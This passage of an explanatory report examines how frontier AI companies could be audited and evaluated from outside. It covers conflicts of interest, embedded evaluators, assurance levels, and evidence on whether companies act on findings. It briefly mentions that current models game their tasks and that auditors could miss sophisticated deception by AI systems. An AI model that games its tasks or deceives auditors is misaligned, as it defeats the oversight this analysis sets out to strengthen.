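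The opinion follows a set form and states how much confidence it offers. "Limited" assurance involves less checking than "reasonable" assurance. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. The company and an oversight body would receive the full findings, while the public would get a structured statement of what the assessors examined, their overall result and its limitations. Readers of Larkfield's statement would then learn that the model had one attempt at each question.

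Investors can sue a financial auditor that issues a bad opinion, and regulators can punish it. Liability is harder to arrange for AI auditors because they are small and the possible damages are enormous. An auditor that could go bankrupt over one mistake might refuse to audit the most dangerous models, which need auditing most. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow good practice from liability, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

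### When the client pays

In financial auditing, the company being audited pays the auditor, which is a well-known flaw. An auditor that criticizes its client may lose next year's contract. It has even more to lose if it also sells the client consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors. The Act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The board's audit committee, instead of managers, now hires the auditor. Other safeguards include waiting periods before people move between an auditor and its client, and limits on how much of a firm's income can come from one client. There is also evidence that audits improve when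 the lead auditor must sign the findings personally.

These remedies reduce the conflict, but the client still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, although the PCAOB had begun work several years earlier. They want researchers to urgently study other arrangements, such as payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They don't recommend one yet because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

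Some of the remedies would also be hard to copy. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their fees. A specialist firm that audited only the accord's six signatories would get almost 17 percent of its fees from each, even if they all paid equally. It would need other clients or a higher limit.

### A yearly check of procedures

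The yearly third-party check of procedures in Anthropic's policy resembles an audit in one important way, because the reviewer compares the company's conduct with a written standard. Much of the evidence should be clear-cut. For example, the reviewer might check whether at least 200 employees received each full risk report and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust approved the outside reviewers.

But Anthropic wrote the standard, and the reviewer does not have to judge outcomes. For example, a reviewer could confirm that the chief executive approved a risk report on time without checking whether the report overlooked the contractors' platforms.

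Checking procedures is still useful, because experts who disagree in good faith about whether a risk is "very low" should usually agree on whether a report came out in August. The check would help readers most if the reviewer published a list of the procedures it examined and any exceptions it found.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to a more ambitious arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) explains that many risks depend on internal systems that outsiders cannot examine properly from a distance, such as the software that monitors a company's own AI agents. An evaluator on site can also follow up an unexpected finding in person with whoever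 is responsible.

METR's short stays at Anthropic and OpenAI served as pilots. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how limited even inside access can be. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

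Anthropic's first lasting partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

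Choosing Accenture raises the same conflict-of-interest problem as Enron's auditor. Accenture already had a multiyear deal to help businesses use Anthropic's models and planned to train 30,000 people on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Earlier in 2026, it forecast that its work with Anthropic and other important AI partners would more than double in the coming year. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture other business.

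On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. The letter would rule out evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Based on the published facts, Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

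METR is using its own funding for an arrangement, announced on October 15, that gives six of its employees Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

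Most other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR has top-tier access.

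Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would have to explain any refusal to give them information and publish which of their recommendations it intended to adopt. The evaluators could take serious concerns to the board. Readers could then follow a problem from discovery to repair, which they usually cannot do now.

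An embedded evaluator is closer to a bank examiner than to a financial auditor, because examiners also work on site at large banks. But examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and that some important ones would go unread.

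According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's proposal on how governments could support such evaluators is due on December 15 and will cover who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

### A standards body and a scale of confidence

A shared standard might come from the industry. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models instead.

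A common auditing body would make results easier to compare and prevent companies from choosing the most lenient test. But if the companies controlled it, they could agree on a test they all expected to pass. Rivals testing one another's models would have more reason to look for faults, though they could also go easy on one another because their own models would be tested in turn.

Brundage and colleagues propose a different body that, like the PCAOB, would inspect auditors, set standards for their work and take away the credentials of bad ones. Governments would approve its standards, and much of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing. The two proposals could work together, with one body deciding how to test a model and the other checking that auditors do it properly.

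They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that nobody mistakes a quick audit for a thorough one. The cost estimates below, from January 2026, are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
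| AAL-2, moderate | Months; logs, internal safety arguments and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

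An AAL-1 auditor could discover Larkfield's higher score but wouldn't have a good chance of learning whether anyone at the company already knew about it. An AAL-2 auditor would, because it would have access to release decisions and staff.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's arrangement at Anthropic has features of both AAL-2 and AAL-3. Its access to staff and internal systems resembles AAL-2, and it meets one AAL-3 condition, that the auditor's money come from outside the company. But an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything, including the model architecture, which METR cannot see.

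The accord doesn't specify an assurance level, so a company could buy a three-week AAL-1 assessment of one model and truthfully announce that it had an external auditor.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. The center's researchers collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. They classified 211 as adverse findings about a specific model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

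They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found no proportionate response of this kind for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

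Companies may have acted on more than 14 percent of the warnings, because the study would count a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57 percent. Some of the problems that government testers found and developers fixed before release may never have appeared in a public report. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, also contributed to both the auditing and the embedded-assessment proposals, so he is hardly neutral on whether the current system works.

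But the missing responses are a problem even if the fixes exist, because nobody outside the company can tell whether it acted on a warning or ignored it. In a financial audit, if the company doesn't correct a serious error in its accounts, the auditor reports the error in its opinion. AI evaluators could do something similar by listing their earlier findings in each new report and marking which ones they had confirmed as fixed.

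Evaluators describe an unequal relationship with AI developers. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio scaled back its work to fit that schedule but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

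More time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very hard to know whether results from one setting generalize to any other. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can vary. But Mallen thinks evaluators have found important and fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they are not doing so in pursuit of a long-term goal.

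This is a good reason to be cautious about a formal opinion that a model is safe, but a weaker objection to auditing records. Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts fairly describe its finances, not whether the company will prosper. An AI auditor could likewise check a company's test records without a reliable theory of how models will behave in future.

### The case against a mandate

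Illinois has gone further than the accord. Charnock and colleagues cite its SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Amodei's principles for federal legislation also include auditing. There are four main arguments against requiring audits more widely.

Cost is one concern, though the fees are small for the largest companies. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, enough for 200 audits at the AAL-2 estimate of $1 million each. Time is a bigger burden, because engineers have to answer the auditor's questions and a careful audit might not finish before the model it covers is replaced. Auditing the company continuously would avoid starting again with each release. For a start-up, even a basic audit might be enough to deter it from releasing a product,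 so a mandate would need a sensible threshold.

Another problem is secrecy, because an auditor who sees how a company trains its models could leak the method or take it to a competitor. Other industries manage this risk by having auditors work on site, splitting sensitive material between teams and making people wait before they join a rival. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Even with these precautions, auditors would remember what they learned, and a few auditors shared by all the leading developers would know a great deal. But the precautions protect secrets while auditors are handling them, so the company has less need to redact the published report.

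There are also very few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the specialist organizations probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. If each of the accord's six signatories needed a team of 30, they would need 180 people in total, and audits of companies in China or Europe would require more. Many of the best-qualified people also have friends or former colleagues at the companies, or own shares in them. Training academics and letting specialists work under a larger audit firm would help, but not by December 31. A mandate that began with AAL-1 and became stricter as the profession grew would be more realistic than demanding the highest levels immediately.

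The most serious objection is that a bad audit could be worse than none. Customers and officials might become less cautious after seeing a certificate, even if the auditor had examined the wrong system or the company had changed a filter after the audit. Companies could also learn to satisfy the checklist without becoming any safer. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit opinion state its assurance level and the conditions it depends on, and that it lapse when those conditions change. For example, a certificate for a model with a particular filter would lapse if the company removed the filter.

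Even an auditor's honest opinion may not change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", which she thinks should include measurement standards and a requirement to fix the problems testers find. The accord makes each company's board responsible for seeing that problems are fixed, but if a board decides that a problem can wait, the auditor has no one else to report it to.
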